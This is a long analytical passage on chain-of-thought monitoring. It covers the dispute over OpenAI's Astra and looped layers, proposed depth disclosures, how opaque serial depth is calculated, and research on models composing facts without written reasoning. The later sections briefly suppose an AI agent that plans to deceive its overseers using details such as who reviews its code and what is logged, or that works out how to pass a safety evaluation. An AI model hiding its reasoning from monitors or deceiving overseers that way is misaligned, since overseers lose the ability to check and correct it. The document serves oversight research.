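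Companies would first report how much hidden reasoning their architectures allow, and outsiders would verify the reports. Redwood Research suggests opaque serial depth as the main measure, and its *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* explains how to calculate it. A company could give the figure as a multiple of an open model's depth and keep its own design secret. The verifiers might not need to see the design either, if they could interview employees and employees could report false claims to them. Another possible measure compares what a model can do without a chain of thought with what it can do overall. If a new method improved performance without a chain of thought much faster than past trends would predict, that would suggest the method had made hidden reasoning easier. Ideally, companies would also disclose whether their agents communicate with each other through internal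 vectors.

Redwood also wants companies to share their evidence on monitorability and give outside experts the unredacted results. The experts would check that the company had described the evidence accurately, run their own experiments, and publish their findings. This would happen regularly, for example every six months, and perhaps also whenever a new method produced a model with much greater hidden depth.

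Finally, each company would publish a policy on architectures that allow more hidden reasoning. The policy would explain how the company identifies these architectures, what evidence would show that one was harmless, and how the company weighs performance against monitorability. Each company would also say roughly how much it invests in them, for example by giving the share of research computing and the number of researchers.

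Redwood Research doesn't propose a maximum depth, so a company could comply while building models that nobody can monitor. The disclosures would make that choice visible and let competitors check whether others were still avoiding it. They would also reveal some intellectual property, which Redwood thinks the public interest justifies. Achiam has a related concern about news reports on technical methods, which he thinks help frontier capabilities spread.

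Others want companies to make a joint promise. Kahn reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard with proper technical specifications. Korbak, who now works at OpenAI, doesn't think Astra crosses the line, but would like the leading companies to commit never to train a frontier-scale model whose reasoning nobody can monitor.

The confusion over Astra also led to calls for legislation. Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst who thought the alarm was mistaken, compared the episode to arguing on social media about the finances of a listed company that has no audited accounts. He wants laws that establish independent audits and technical assessments of AI companies and leave experts free to tell the government and the public what they find. Pachocki has called for widely mandated safety bars, which auditors, government agencies or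 international bodies could enforce. *Astra is hard to monitor* also supports legislation, but argues that governments don't yet have the institutions for this work and that some voluntary agreement will have to come first.

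## The case for limited recurrence, and how hidden depth is measured

A third view is that looped layers are acceptable as long as they don't make the model much deeper. On this view, oversight depends on how much computation a model can do in sequence between written tokens, regardless of whether that depth comes from new layers or from running the same layers again.

*The Specter Of Neuralese*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates limited recurrence with a four-layer model. The model runs layer 1 once, loops through layers 2 and 3 three times, and then runs layer 4 once, so the depth is 1 + (3 × 2) + 1 = 8. The essay argues that this is no worse for oversight than an ordinary eight-layer model, which developers were always free to build. GPT-2 had 48 layers and GPT-3 had 96, and nobody complained. That precedent is weaker than it looks, because those models came out before developers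 relied on written reasoning for oversight.

The essay also argues that looping is a poor substitute for real layers. An eight-layer model has eight sets of parameters to store knowledge and methods, while a four-layer model looped twice has only four. Astral Codex Ten compares looping to giving the same mathematician more time, and adding layers to hiring a better mathematician. If that comparison is right, a looped model should do less hidden reasoning than an ordinary model of the same depth. But Saunshi and colleagues found that a 12-layer model looped twice beat a 24-layer model on maths word problems, so the comparison may not hold for reasoning.

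### The dispute over Astra

*The Information* published its report about Astra on 1 September 2026. According to Hashim, the claim that the model used "recurrent depth", another name for looped layers, came from one anonymous source "with knowledge of Astra's development". Greenblatt responded that, if the report was accurate, this might be the worst development so far for AI safety and security.

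Pachocki replied within hours. He wrote that the depth of the computation graph for OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He also said that OpenAI cared deeply about chain-of-thought monitoring and would share more about Astra's architecture later. He thought monitoring was becoming harder, but "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes".

Pachocki's reply neither confirmed nor denied that Astra loops its layers. When Hashim asked for more detail, OpenAI referred him back to that reply. Kahn treats the looping as established. He reports that Pachocki and several colleagues said OpenAI had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible, which comes close to a confirmation if his paraphrase is accurate. OpenAI still hasn't said which layers repeat, how many times they run, or whether it trained Astra to use more loops than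 it now allows.

The factor of two is also hard to interpret because OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth. Astral Codex Ten assumes 120 layers as an illustration, which would allow Astra up to 240. But the models just before Astra may have been shallower than GPT-4. If they had 80 layers, a 240-layer Astra would be three times as deep as they were, and Pachocki's statement would still be true. Redwood Research considers a twofold or threefold increase over those models possible.

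Pachocki's answer reassured some critics about Astra itself, but Greenblatt still worried that OpenAI could easily add loops later. Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood Research, was among those who feared a race towards more heavily looped models. Looping does make depth easier to change. A developer who wants a deeper ordinary model has to run the extra layers throughout training, and can't add more once training is over. A looped model can be trained mostly with a few loops and then run with more. Geiping and colleagues ran theirs with 64 loops, a number they had rarely used in training.

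Defenders of limited looping can reply that more loops often aren't worth the computation, and the later Ouro models use only four. But that depends on what developers will find profitable, which OpenAI's present restraint doesn't settle. A company could address the worry more directly by disclosing both the depth it uses and the greatest depth at which the model still works well.

### From layers to circuits

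Everyone in this dispute needs a way to measure depth, but counting layers works only for models of similar design. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind ask whether a step that only rescales a vector should count as a layer, and whether an attention layer is deeper than a simple linear one. They avoid these questions by using circuit depth, a measure from the theory of computation.

A circuit breaks a computation into small operations, called gates, connected by wires that carry numbers. In the DeepMind definition, a gate either combines two numbers, such as by adding them, multiplying them or taking the larger, or applies a function to a single number. The function must be analytic, which roughly means very smooth, or consist of analytic pieces. The depth of the circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Gates that run in parallel don't add to the depth,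 so adding n numbers has a depth of log₂ n, rounded up. For eight numbers this is three, as in the earlier example.

Take a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

- Each unit in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a parameter and applies a simple function to the result, for a depth of 2.
- Each unit in the second hidden layer multiplies four numbers by parameters (depth 1), adds the products (depth 2) and applies the function (depth 1), for a depth of 4.
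- The output unit multiplies and adds in the same way but applies no function, for a depth of 3.

The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

Many different circuits can compute the same function, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the depth of a network f by its shallowest circuit:

depth(f) = min over circuits C of (max over paths P in C of length(P))

The minimum covers only circuits whose size is at most polynomial in the number of parameters. Without this limit, a circuit could look up every answer in a huge table, and a network that reasoned at length would appear shallow. In practice nobody can find the shallowest circuit for a large network, so researchers build one circuit that works and report its depth as an upper bound.

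Opaque serial depth extends the idea of depth to a model's whole response, treated as one large circuit. The circuit contains a copy of the network for every token, with wires from each copy's output to the inputs of the later copies. Certain points in the circuit are marked as interpretable. In an ordinary transformer, these are the prompt and all the tokens the model writes. Each interpretable point is produced from the interpretable points before it by a computation of some depth, and the opaque serial depth is the largest of these depths. It is therefore a limit on how long the model can compute in sequence without producing anything readable.

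### What counts as readable

The result depends heavily on which points count as interpretable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that no precise test exists. They suggest checking whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the information at a given point, or looking at how training shaped that information. If training directly rewarded the model for imitating human text there, and other incentives were weak, the words probably mean what they appear to mean.

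Redwood Research turns the second approach into a stricter rule. A point counts as readable only if pre-training taught the model to produce text there, or another medium that people understand, such as code or images. The developer must not have added new kinds of output, such as invented tokens or internal vectors, or retrained the model to use ordinary tokens to encode something else. Training also must not have backpropagated through the tokens, which would treat them as continuous quantities to be tuned for use by later layers. A company can apply these rules before it trains a model, so they are useful for deciding whether to train it.

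The two definitions give different results for models that blend several possible tokens into one vector, as *Multiplex Thinking* proposes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would still count blends based on the model's token probabilities as interpretable, because they are made of ordinary tokens and the training is unchanged. Redwood Research would not, because such blends do not appear in pre-training. For a model that reasons through 1,000 blended steps, the choice of definition changes its opaque serial depth by a factor of about 1,000.

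### Ordinary, looped and continuous-thought models compared

Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated a depth of 4,490 for Gemma 3 1B, a 26-layer Google model with about a billion parameters, at its maximum text length. Twenty-two of the layers attend to only the last 512 tokens and add 169 each. The other four attend to the whole text and add 181 each. The steps at the bottom and top of the network add 48.

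Redwood Research got 1,954 for the same model. Its circuits have at most 10²⁶ gates, but each gate can apply any function to two 32-bit values. One gate can therefore multiply two numbers by fixed parameters, add the products and apply a function to the sum. Under the DeepMind rules, this takes three gates in sequence. Redwood also packs pairs of 16-bit numbers together and runs some of the rescaling in parallel with other work. DeepMind's automatic calculator, which doesn't use many such shortcuts, gives 5,728.

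A single model can thus have three quite different depths, so a figure is useful only when compared with another calculated the same way. Redwood therefore wants companies to report depth as a multiple of a public model's depth. Pachocki gave a multiple, but the depth of the model used for comparison is secret.

For a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of length d and a text of S tokens, Redwood Research gives an approximate formula:

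depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. Gemma 3 1B has vectors of length 1,152 and a maximum text length of 32,768 tokens, so the formula gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976, close to the detailed result. Doubling the text length adds only one unit per layer.

In Redwood's detailed count, the 26 layers contribute 1,922 and choosing the output token contributes 32. The table uses these figures to compare the real model with two hypothetical versions.

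| Version of Gemma 3 1B | Calculation | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with a written chain of 1,000 tokens | 1,922 + 32 | 1,954 |
| All layers looped four times for each token | (4 × 1,922) + 32 | 7,720 |
| 1,000 continuous thoughts before the answer | (1,001 × 1,922) + 32 | about 1.92 million |

The written chain adds nothing to the first figure because each readable token ends one hidden path and starts another. Each continuous thought extends the path by the full depth of the network. If the looped model repeated only some of its layers, looping would multiply only the depth of those layers.

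The comparison supports the view that a few loops are a much smaller change than a long series of continuous thoughts. They can still be a large change by historical standards. Redwood Research found that the depth of open models has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters they use for each token. If training computation keeps growing fivefold a year, this implies that depth will grow about 22% a year and double every three to four years. A developer who doubles a model's depth by looping gets three to four years of growth at once. A looped model may be no harder to oversee than an ordinary model of the same depth, but the ordinary model would probably have arrived later.

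Among open models with a written chain of thought, Redwood also found none with a depth above 17,000, and it would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. These figures give outsiders a rough idea of what is normal, but not of how much depth is dangerous, which depends on how much hidden reasoning a harmful task requires.

### When loops share stored results

The calculation for looped models assumes that a limit on loops per token also limits the depth of the whole response. Some designs break this assumption because of how they store earlier results.

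In an ordinary model, each layer reads only its own part of the KV cache, the record of earlier tokens, so layer 10 reads only what layer 10 stored. A hidden path can therefore pass through the layers only once, however long the text is. The same limit applies to a looped model that keeps a separate cache for each loop, because loop 3 on a new token reads only what loop 3 stored for earlier tokens.

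Keeping a separate record for each loop takes a lot of memory, and Geiping and colleagues describe a way to save some by reusing the space. If a model runs ten loops but has room to store only five, loop 6 overwrites what loop 1 stored, loop 7 overwrites what loop 2 stored, and so on. On the next token, loop 1 therefore reads a result from loop 6 of the previous token. Loop 6 then stores a new result in the same place, and loop 1 of the following token can build on that.

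Each token can lengthen the hidden computation by five loops in this way. After 1,000 tokens, the path could be about 5,000 loops long, although no token went through more than ten. Geiping and colleagues note that sharing makes the computation deeper than the number of loops.

Redwood Research agrees that the depth of such a model would grow in proportion to the number of tokens. *Opaque serial depth* describes a related case in which attention also passes results sideways from token to token. This lengthens the longest hidden path from about L steps to about L + T, where T is the number of tokens. Brown-Cohen and colleagues reach a similar result for older recurrent networks, which carry a running state from each token to the next.

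This is a sound objection to counting loops per token, but it concerns what an architecture allows. A model would still have to learn during training to pass a long line of reasoning through the shared record, and it might not. It is also easy to check whether the objection applies to a given model, because that depends on which loops can read which stored results.

OpenAI hasn't disclosed how Astra stores them. A factor of two would rule out this kind of growth if Pachocki was using "depth" as the DeepMind paper does, to cover every hidden path through the whole response, but not if he was counting only the layers that each token passes through. His reply didn't specify which he meant.

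### What depth leaves out

Opaque serial depth describes what an architecture permits, so it doesn't change when a model learns to use its layers better. Redwood Research says that training a model to combine several written steps into one forward pass leaves its depth the same. A developer could therefore use composed facts or a curriculum to train a model to write less of its reasoning, and the reported depth would not change.

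Depth also doesn't measure the quality of the written reasoning. If reinforcement learning gradually turns a model's chain of thought into gibberish, the tokens still count as readable under Redwood's rules. Redwood accepts this because a company can't know before training how legible the chain of thought will be.

In OpenAI's own tests, covered in a later section, Astra's chain of thought was less monitorable than those of earlier models. Redwood Research thinks greater depth may have contributed substantially but says the cause is unclear, while Pachocki attributes the general decline in monitorability to other causes. Knowing Astra's exact depth wouldn't show which explanation is right.

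Readable intermediate results may also fail to explain the reasoning between them. A text diffusion model drafts many tokens at once and revises them over several rounds. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a model whose draft changes from "The answer is 8" to "The answer is 7". Both sentences are readable, but neither explains the change. Such a model can have the same opaque serial depth as one that writes out its reasoning step by step.

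Developers often train one model on another's outputs. Redwood Research worries that a shallow model trained on a deep model's outputs could learn to hide messages in its chain of thought, even if it could never have worked out the technique alone. Measuring the shallow model's depth would not reveal this, so Redwood suggests that companies disclose when they train on the outputs of very deep models.

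The measure can also overstate how much hidden reasoning a model could do. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open Chinese model, repeatedly rescales small groups of 16 numbers. Each of its 61 layers does this twice, adding a depth of 100 each time, for a total of 12,200. The rescaling uses no learned parameters and very little computation, so the model couldn't use it to hide a plan. Redwood Research calls this a flaw in its definition of depth. Without these operations, the longest remaining path is 25% shorter. Moonshot's Kimi-K3 is a less clear case. Its unusual form of attention adds depth that Redwood finds somewhat concerning, though probably less so than the same depth from ordinary layers.

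Depth also doesn't capture how many models are working together. A group of deep models that exchange internal vectors can do far more hidden work than the same models exchanging text, even if the depth is about the same. Redwood Research therefore proposes a second measure, the total computation done by models connected without readable text between them. This measure wouldn't replace depth, because an ordinary model reading a long text already does a lot of hidden computation in parallel.

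### Where the three views part

Advocates of hidden reasoning, defenders of written reasoning and those who would allow limited looping disagree partly about facts. One open question is whether training on composed facts, or looping, teaches a model to combine facts that never appeared together in training. Another is whether continuous thoughts can replace a long written chain, which matters because they would increase hidden depth far more than a few loops would. It is also unclear how much today's large models can already do without written steps, and whether that ability depends mainly on depth or on training. A limit on depth would do little about improvements that come from training. The last question is whether overseers can recover the missing reasoning from a model's internal states, which would make losing written steps less harmful.

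## Whether training on composed facts teaches composition in general

The most direct remedy is to add composed facts to the training text. Models trained this way get better at questions like the one about Zinedine's closest friend. They may have learned a method for combining any two facts they know, or they may only have stored more answers.

To test whether a model has learned to compose facts in general, researchers control which facts appear in the composed training examples. In the easier test, only the combination of facts is new. Suppose Thierry is both Zinedine's closest friend and Lilian's brother. A model trained on questions about the birth city of Zinedine's closest friend and the birthday of Lilian's brother is then asked for the birthday of Zinedine's closest friend. It has already practised using the friendship as a first step and Thierry's birthday as a second. A stricter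 test, called held-out composition, uses facts that appeared in training only on their own. A model with a general method should pass both tests.

### Separate documents, shared documents and prompts

Balesni and colleagues tried to teach models to combine facts by training them on examples. They invented 693 chains, each linking a person to a spouse and the spouse to a birth city. For 450 chains, the training data included the two single facts and the composed question, answered both directly and with written steps. For the other 243, which were used for testing, it included only the single facts. Every question came in 30 wordings so that the models would learn the facts and not just specific sentences.

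All four models could answer the test questions when they wrote out the steps, but they scored at chance when they had to answer directly (see the first section). A model can improve without getting more answers right, so Balesni and colleagues also checked how much probability the two open models gave to the correct city. They gave it about as much as a city picked at random from the other answers, so training on the 450 worked examples had not detectably helped them with the other 243 chains.

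To help the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 with the first step, the researchers then added a training objective that rewarded it for representing the spouse in its tenth layer while it read a composed question. The model learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones, and its direct answers stayed at chance.

Accuracy rose above chance when the two facts always appeared in the same training document. This may not be composition, because if "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing" always appear together, a model can learn to associate Russ with Showing directly. The benefit also shrank as more text separated the two facts. With facts about three other chains in between, accuracy fell but stayed above chance. With ten, it dropped to chance, although the model still gave the correct city slightly more probability than a random one.

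Models also scored above chance without extra training when the prompt contained both facts, mixed in with the facts from ten other chains. Here the model doesn't have to retrieve either fact from its parameters, because it can attend to both in the prompt.

The clearest success was the experiment with Kevin's favourite programming language, which combined an invented fact with one from the model's original training. Balesni and colleagues ran 17 versions of the experiment on Llama 3, with 63 kinds of question. The model knew almost all the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, and it answered about 20% of the composed questions without written steps. It can't have memorised these answers, because no earlier text mentioned the invented people. The result surprised Balesni and colleagues, who did not explain it.

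They also point out a possible weakness in their negative result. In their data, each spouse appeared in two single facts and at most one composed fact, but earlier research suggested that models need a much higher proportion of composed facts before they stop memorising and start combining facts.

### Grokking and the ratio of composed to atomic facts

That research was *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024), which describes an eight-layer transformer trained from scratch on 40,000 atomic facts, 20 for each of 2,000 invented entities. In training, 5% of these facts appeared only on their own. The researchers combined the other 38,000 into composed facts and put some of those in the training data. The ratio φ is the number of composed facts in training divided by the number of atomic facts used to make them. At φ = 7.2, the training data held about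 274,000 composed facts.

After 14,000 training steps, the model had memorised nearly everything it was shown, but it had never got more than 9% of new combinations right. Most developers would stop training at this point. Wang and colleagues kept training for about 50 times as long, and accuracy on new combinations rose to almost 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

Their explanation is that combining facts eventually takes less storage than memorising the combinations. A model that memorises has to store more than 310,000 atomic and composed facts. A model that combines needs to store fewer than 80,000, counting the atomic facts in its lower layers and a second copy, in its upper layers, of those it uses as second steps. Training included weight decay, which steadily pushes parameters towards smaller values and so favours the more compact solution in the long run.

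The experiments confirmed several predictions of this explanation. A higher φ makes memorising less efficient but hardly affects the efficiency of combining, so the switch should come sooner. At φ = 18, the model reached 97% on new combinations before it had finished memorising the training data. As predicted, adding more entities at the same φ made no difference, and stronger weight decay sped up the switch. Measurements inside the model also showed that the upper layers gradually began to use the bridge entity during the long delay.

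Accuracy stayed at zero on the 5% of facts set aside, even when φ was raised or training ran for 2 million steps. The same account of storage explains this, because training never used those facts as a second step and so gave the model no pressure to store a second copy of them. Grokking therefore produces a real method that works on combinations absent from training, but only for facts that appeared in other composed examples.

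Transformers can do better on kinds of reasoning other than composition. Wang and colleagues also trained models to compare two entities, such as which of two people is older. After grokking, the models could compare entities even when the facts about them had appeared in training only on their own, never in a comparison. A model can look up both ages at once in the same lower layers, so it needs only one copy of each fact. This suggests that composition is hard because the model has to do one lookup after another, not because it is generally unable to learn rules from examples.

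In a harder version of the comparison task, the model had to work out missing ages from other comparisons. The small grokked model got 99% right. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both since superseded, had the facts in their prompts but scored no more than 37%, compared with 33% for guessing. Gemini did much worse when it wrote out its reasoning. Intensive training on a closed set of facts can therefore produce strong reasoning without written steps, at least where the lookups can run in parallel.

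### Raising the ratio with synthetic facts

Ordinary text contains few composed facts for each atomic one. *Grokking in the Wild* (Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci, 2025) shows that a set of atomic facts can also supply only a limited number of composed ones. If an entity has b facts on average, each atomic fact leads on to about b others, so the ratio of two-hop facts to atomic facts can't be much above b. For n hops, the limit is about bⁿ⁻¹. In the experiments on grokking, b was 20. In 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of questions based on Wikipedia, the ratio of composed to atomic facts is only about 0.5.

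Abramov and colleagues raised it by generating more facts. For composed questions, the procedure has four steps:

1. A language model turns the original text into a graph, with entities as points and relations as links.
2. The procedure adds new links, which are new atomic facts, without creating loops in the graph.
3. It picks out paths of two or three links. Each path is a composed fact.
4. A language model rewrites each path as an ordinary question.

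This turned 200 atomic and 100 composed facts into 800 and 5,000, or 6.25 composed facts per atomic fact. For comparison questions, such as whether two museums are in the same country, a simpler procedure generated new places and paired them. It turned 120 atomic facts and 60 comparisons into 1,000 and 8,000, or 8 comparisons per atomic fact.

The researchers then trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch for up to 300,000 steps. The table gives results from the best of three runs, on facts written as short triplets such as "Paris, country, France".

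| Type of question | New combinations of practised facts | Facts that training presented only on their own |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 100% | 96% |
| Composition | 93% | 7% |

The paper's headline figure of 95–100% comes from the comparison results. On held-out composition, the extra data raised accuracy only from 3% to 7%. When full Wikipedia paragraphs replaced the triplets, learning was slower and the gains were smaller.

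Abramov and colleagues treat the ratio as a threshold above which a model learns to generalise, and put it at about 3.6 for slow grokking. But in the earlier experiments the ratio affected how quickly a model learned new combinations, and held-out composition failed at every ratio. The 7% is what we would expect from those experiments, and it makes it less likely that Balesni and colleagues failed only because their ratio was too low.

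Some of the generated facts were false. Abramov and colleagues report that false facts can even help, because they force the model to rely on how facts connect rather than on what it has memorized about an entity. They leave measuring how much the false facts displace true ones to future work. A developer of a general-purpose model would need that measurement before using the method.

### Longer chains and the order of training

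Training a model to compose facts takes much more data as chains get longer. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) arranged 500 invented people in five tiers of 100. Each person below the top tier had 20 relations, such as "instructor" or "teacher", each leading to someone in the next tier up. Each question started from one of the 100 people in the bottom tier and followed k relations, so there were 100 × 20ᵏ possible questions.

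The table shows how many questions a small GPT-2 model had to train on to get at least 80% of new questions right. The figures are approximate because the researchers increased the number of training questions in large steps, and they tried only one number for two-hop questions.

| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions needed | Share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% |
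| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 16 million | 2 million | 12.5% |

Each extra hop multiplied the number of training questions needed by ten. With half the number needed for four-hop questions, accuracy was only 6%. Yao and colleagues traced this increase to the number of possible sequences of relations. When they allowed only one relation in each of the first two steps, the model learned to answer four-hop questions from the original 20,000 training questions.

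The falling share in the last column shows that the model did more than memorise, since it answered questions from the roughly 14 million it had never seen. But these questions were all new combinations of practised facts, so the experiment doesn't test held-out composition. In the two-hop case, the training questions drew on only 2,000 second steps, so the model practised each one about ten times on average.

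A curriculum reduced the cost considerably. The model first trained on two-hop questions, then on two-hop and three-hop questions together, and finally on all three lengths. It then needed only 100,000 four-hop questions, a twentieth as many as before. Mixing in the same easier questions from the start made little difference, so the benefit came from the order. Yao and colleagues found that the lower layers learned the first lookup early on, and later stages built on it. The requirement still grew with each hop. (A later section covers curricula that delete written steps.)

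Replacing the information about one bridge entity at a time showed how the trained model used its layers. The first bridge entity mattered mostly in layer 1, the second in layers 2 and 3, and the later ones in higher layers. This suggests that in a small model trained only for this task, the lookups run in order through the layers, and a longer chain needs more layers.

Yao and colleagues support this with a theorem. For a transformer with L layers, H attention heads in each layer, and vectors of d numbers stored at p bits each, some sets of relations require

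L ≥ k / (8pdH)

The proof relies on the fact that the end of the question, where the model produces its answer, has to receive enough information through the attention heads to tell one chain of relations from another. It assumes that the attention pattern doesn't depend on which person the question is about. The bound grows with k but is very loose. For the smallest GPT-2, with 12 heads, vectors of 768 numbers and 16-bit precision, 8pdH is about 1.2 million, so the theorem wouldn't require a second layer until a question had more than a million hops. The experiments are much better evidence that depth limits real models.

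### People who appear in no composed fact

Karmim and colleagues ran the most thorough test of whether better training text can overcome the failure on held-out facts. They divided 100,000 invented people into two groups of 50,000. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthday and an employer, and one friend and one enemy from the same group. The training text included five versions of an ordinary biography for each person, but it included composed facts only about the first group, the exposed people. Nobody in the second, held-out group appeared in a composed fact in any role.

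After this pre-training, the researchers fine-tuned the model on questions about three-quarters of the exposed people. They tested it on the remaining exposed people and on the held-out group.

They compared nine kinds of added text, which differed in two ways. Some named the bridge entity ("Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford") and some left it out ("Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford"). Some used ordinary sentences and some used RDF, a standard notation for writing facts as triplets. Composed facts made up 70% of each training batch in every mixture that included them. The table shows accuracy for a small GPT-2 model.

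| Text added to the biographies | Composed questions, exposed people | Composed questions, held-out people | Single facts, held-out people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% | 97% |
| Single facts in RDF | 1% | 1% | 97% |
| Sentences, bridge unnamed | 54% | 1% | 75% |
| Sentences, bridge named | 2% | 2% | 89% |
| RDF, bridge unnamed | 71% | 1% | 40% |
| RDF, bridge named | 2% | 2% | 37% |
| RDF, both kinds | 69% | 1% | 48% |
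| Sentences, both kinds | 68% | 1% | 79% |
| Sentences and RDF, both kinds | 76% | 1% | 82% |
| All of these | 71% | 1% | 80% |

For held-out people, accuracy on composed questions was only 1% or 2% with every training mixture. The model had forgotten some single facts about these people, but that doesn't fully explain the low accuracy. When Karmim and colleagues counted only cases in which the model answered both single-fact questions correctly, it still got none of the composed questions right.

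Training on text that always named the bridge entity didn't improve accuracy, even for the exposed people. This is probably because the model has already read "Delia Crane" when it has to predict "Ashford", so it can use her birth city without working out who Marcus's friend is. It has to work that out only when the sentence leaves out her name. Named examples did help when combined with unnamed ones, raising accuracy with ordinary sentences from 54% to 68%.

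Even the 76% may overstate how well the model learned to combine facts. The researchers kept the test questions out of fine-tuning, but the pre-training text contained composed facts about the same people and may have stated the answers outright. In the mixture that reached 76%, the model also got only 60% of composed questions right when it knew both single facts. A model that was combining facts should do better when it knows both. If the two figures are comparable, many of the correct answers probably came from memory.

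On three-hop questions, accuracy stayed at 1% or 2% for everyone, including exposed people whose two-hop questions the model answered well. This is another reason to doubt that the model learned a general method. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the added text teaches associations about particular people rather than a reusable way of combining facts.

The added text also made the model worse at recalling single facts. For held-out people, recall fell from 97% to 40% with RDF that left out the bridge entity, and to 37% with RDF that named it. The researchers think the composed facts crowded out the biographies. Recall of names fell most. With the mixture that gave the best results on composed questions, recall of an exposed person's friend fell from 86% to 60%, while recall of birthdays and employers hardly changed.

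This damage depends partly on the model. In a Llama-style model of the same size, recall for held-out people stayed at 99% with unnamed RDF but still fell to 44% with named RDF. The main result was the same. The model correctly answered up to 78% of composed questions about exposed people and no more than 2% of those about held-out people.

Introducing composed facts only during fine-tuning was worse. When the researchers updated all the parameters of a model trained only on biographies, it learned to answer 99% of composed questions about the exposed group, but its recall of single facts about the held-out group fell to 1%.

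### Why a new fact can come first but not second

In these held-out tests, the model hadn't practised composing either fact, so the results don't show which one caused the failure. To separate the two effects, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, trained a small GPT-2 model on facts written as symbols and tested every combination of practised and unpractised facts.

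The model learned in three stages. It first memorised its training data, then answered new combinations of facts that had already appeared in other combinations, as in the experiments on grokking. Much later, it began to answer questions whose first fact had appeared only on its own, as long as the second had appeared in combinations. It never learned to answer questions whose second fact had appeared only on its own. Likewise, with three hops, only the first fact could be missing from the training combinations.

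In a further experiment, Ye and colleagues removed every training question that used some facts the model had practised as a second step. The model could no longer use those facts as a second step, even though it still trained on questions that used them as a first step. The more often a fact appeared as a second step, the sooner the model learned to answer new questions that depended on it.

The first fact transfers because a transformer reads from left to right. In the symbolic data, the single fact begins "Zinedine, friend" and the composed question is "Zinedine, friend, birthday", so the model's internal state after "friend" is the same in both cases. Learning the single fact therefore shapes the state that the model uses for composition. With enough practised facts, the states for new facts come to resemble those the upper layers can already use. This happened when 80% of facts were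 practised, but not when 50% or 30% were.

Ye and colleagues call this success illusory because it is a side effect of overlapping inputs rather than a learned rule. That describes the mechanism fairly, but the distinction matters less to someone monitoring the model, who would see a correct answer with no written step whether or not the model had learned a rule.

The finding may explain the surprising success with Kevin's favourite programming language, where the invented fact came first and the natural fact second. Ordinary text has many sentences that refer to Python indirectly and then say something about it, so the model may have learned to use facts about Python as second steps before the experiment. The questions also mentioned the invented fact first, as in "Consider the favorite programming language of Nadia Hassan-Virtanen. What is its release year?" Nobody has tested this explanation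 directly.

It also suggests an experiment that Karmim and colleagues couldn't run because each person's friends and enemies came from the same group as that person. A model might be able to answer a question about a held-out person whose friend was exposed. If so, the 1% would understate how far composed training carries over. The effect could be weaker in English, because questions often put the second relation first ("the birthday of Zinedine's friend").

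Ye and colleagues also found that a model can represent the bridge entity before it can use it. While the model was still only memorising, a standard decoding method could read the bridge entity from its internal state 92% of the time for practised facts.

### How far the results apply to large models

Most of these models were tiny by current standards. The smallest GPT-2 has 124 million parameters, and Karmim and colleagues' largest model, which had 774 million, was not trained on the composed text. They argue that size wouldn't change the result because adding parameters can't make up for practice missing from training. That is plausible if a model has to store a second copy of each fact, but large models may not work that way. Training text drawn from most of the internet contains composed statements about a huge range of subjects, and a model might learn something more general from them.

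Using more varied relations didn't by itself help the small models generalise. Karmim and colleagues used only two relations as first steps, friend and enemy, which gives a model little to generalise from. But the experiments on grokking used 200 relations, and the models still failed on held-out compositions. The larger models tested by Balesni and colleagues failed too, although they learned their facts in fine-tuning, and facts learned in pre-training may behave differently. Today's largest models can combine many natural facts directly, which a later section examines.

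Real documents are also less orderly than the artificial ones. A long article about a footballer may mention his friend, and later the friend's birthday. Karmim and colleagues leave open whether this kind of text could replace examples written deliberately to combine facts. The shared-document experiment suggests that such text could help when the two facts are close together, though perhaps only by teaching the model particular answers.

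Training can also cover every fact without covering every combination. As the first section described, Venuto and Venuto closed the gap in a small transformer by also training it on each atomic fact in the position it would occupy as a second step. This fits the finding that facts need practice in that role. The extra data grows with the number of facts rather than the far larger number of combinations, but the model still has to store each fact twice. Looped layers, the subject of the next section, are an attempt to avoid the second copy.

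### What narrow transfer would mean for oversight

If composed training works this narrowly in large models, it is a limited threat to chain-of-thought monitoring. A developer couldn't use a modest set of examples to teach a model to combine whatever it knows without writing out the steps. The model would still need to write an intermediate name like "Thierry" when using facts it had learned recently or had rarely used as second steps, so an overseer could still learn something from a missing name. Long chains would be especially hard to hide, because the training they need grows quickly with each hop.

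The protection would be uneven, however, because a model trained heavily on composed facts about software might stop needing written steps in that field while still needing them for biographies. Its average score on composed questions wouldn't show this. An overseer would need to know which subjects the composed examples covered, but a developer who generates synthetic training data at scale might not keep track of that.

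The limit also applies only to facts stored in the model's parameters. An AI agent planning to deceive its overseers would probably rely on details of its current task, such as who reviews its code and which actions the system logs. These details are often in the prompt, where models can combine facts without having practised on them. Balesni and colleagues make a similar point about their own experiments, noting that a model looking for flaws in its reward function, or working out how to pass a safety evaluation, may have most of the relevant facts in its context. They recommend testing monitoring directly, by having agents attempt harmful tasks while another model reads their reasoning.

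## Whether looped layers make composition general

A looped transformer could use one copy of each fact for both lookups, whereas an ordinary transformer needs two copies. In small models built to test this, looping lets a model combine facts that appeared only separately in training, although plain loops often do this poorly. Larger looped language models also depend heavily on their loops, but the only direct test of whether loops can replace written steps in such a model had poor results.

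### How a looped transformer works

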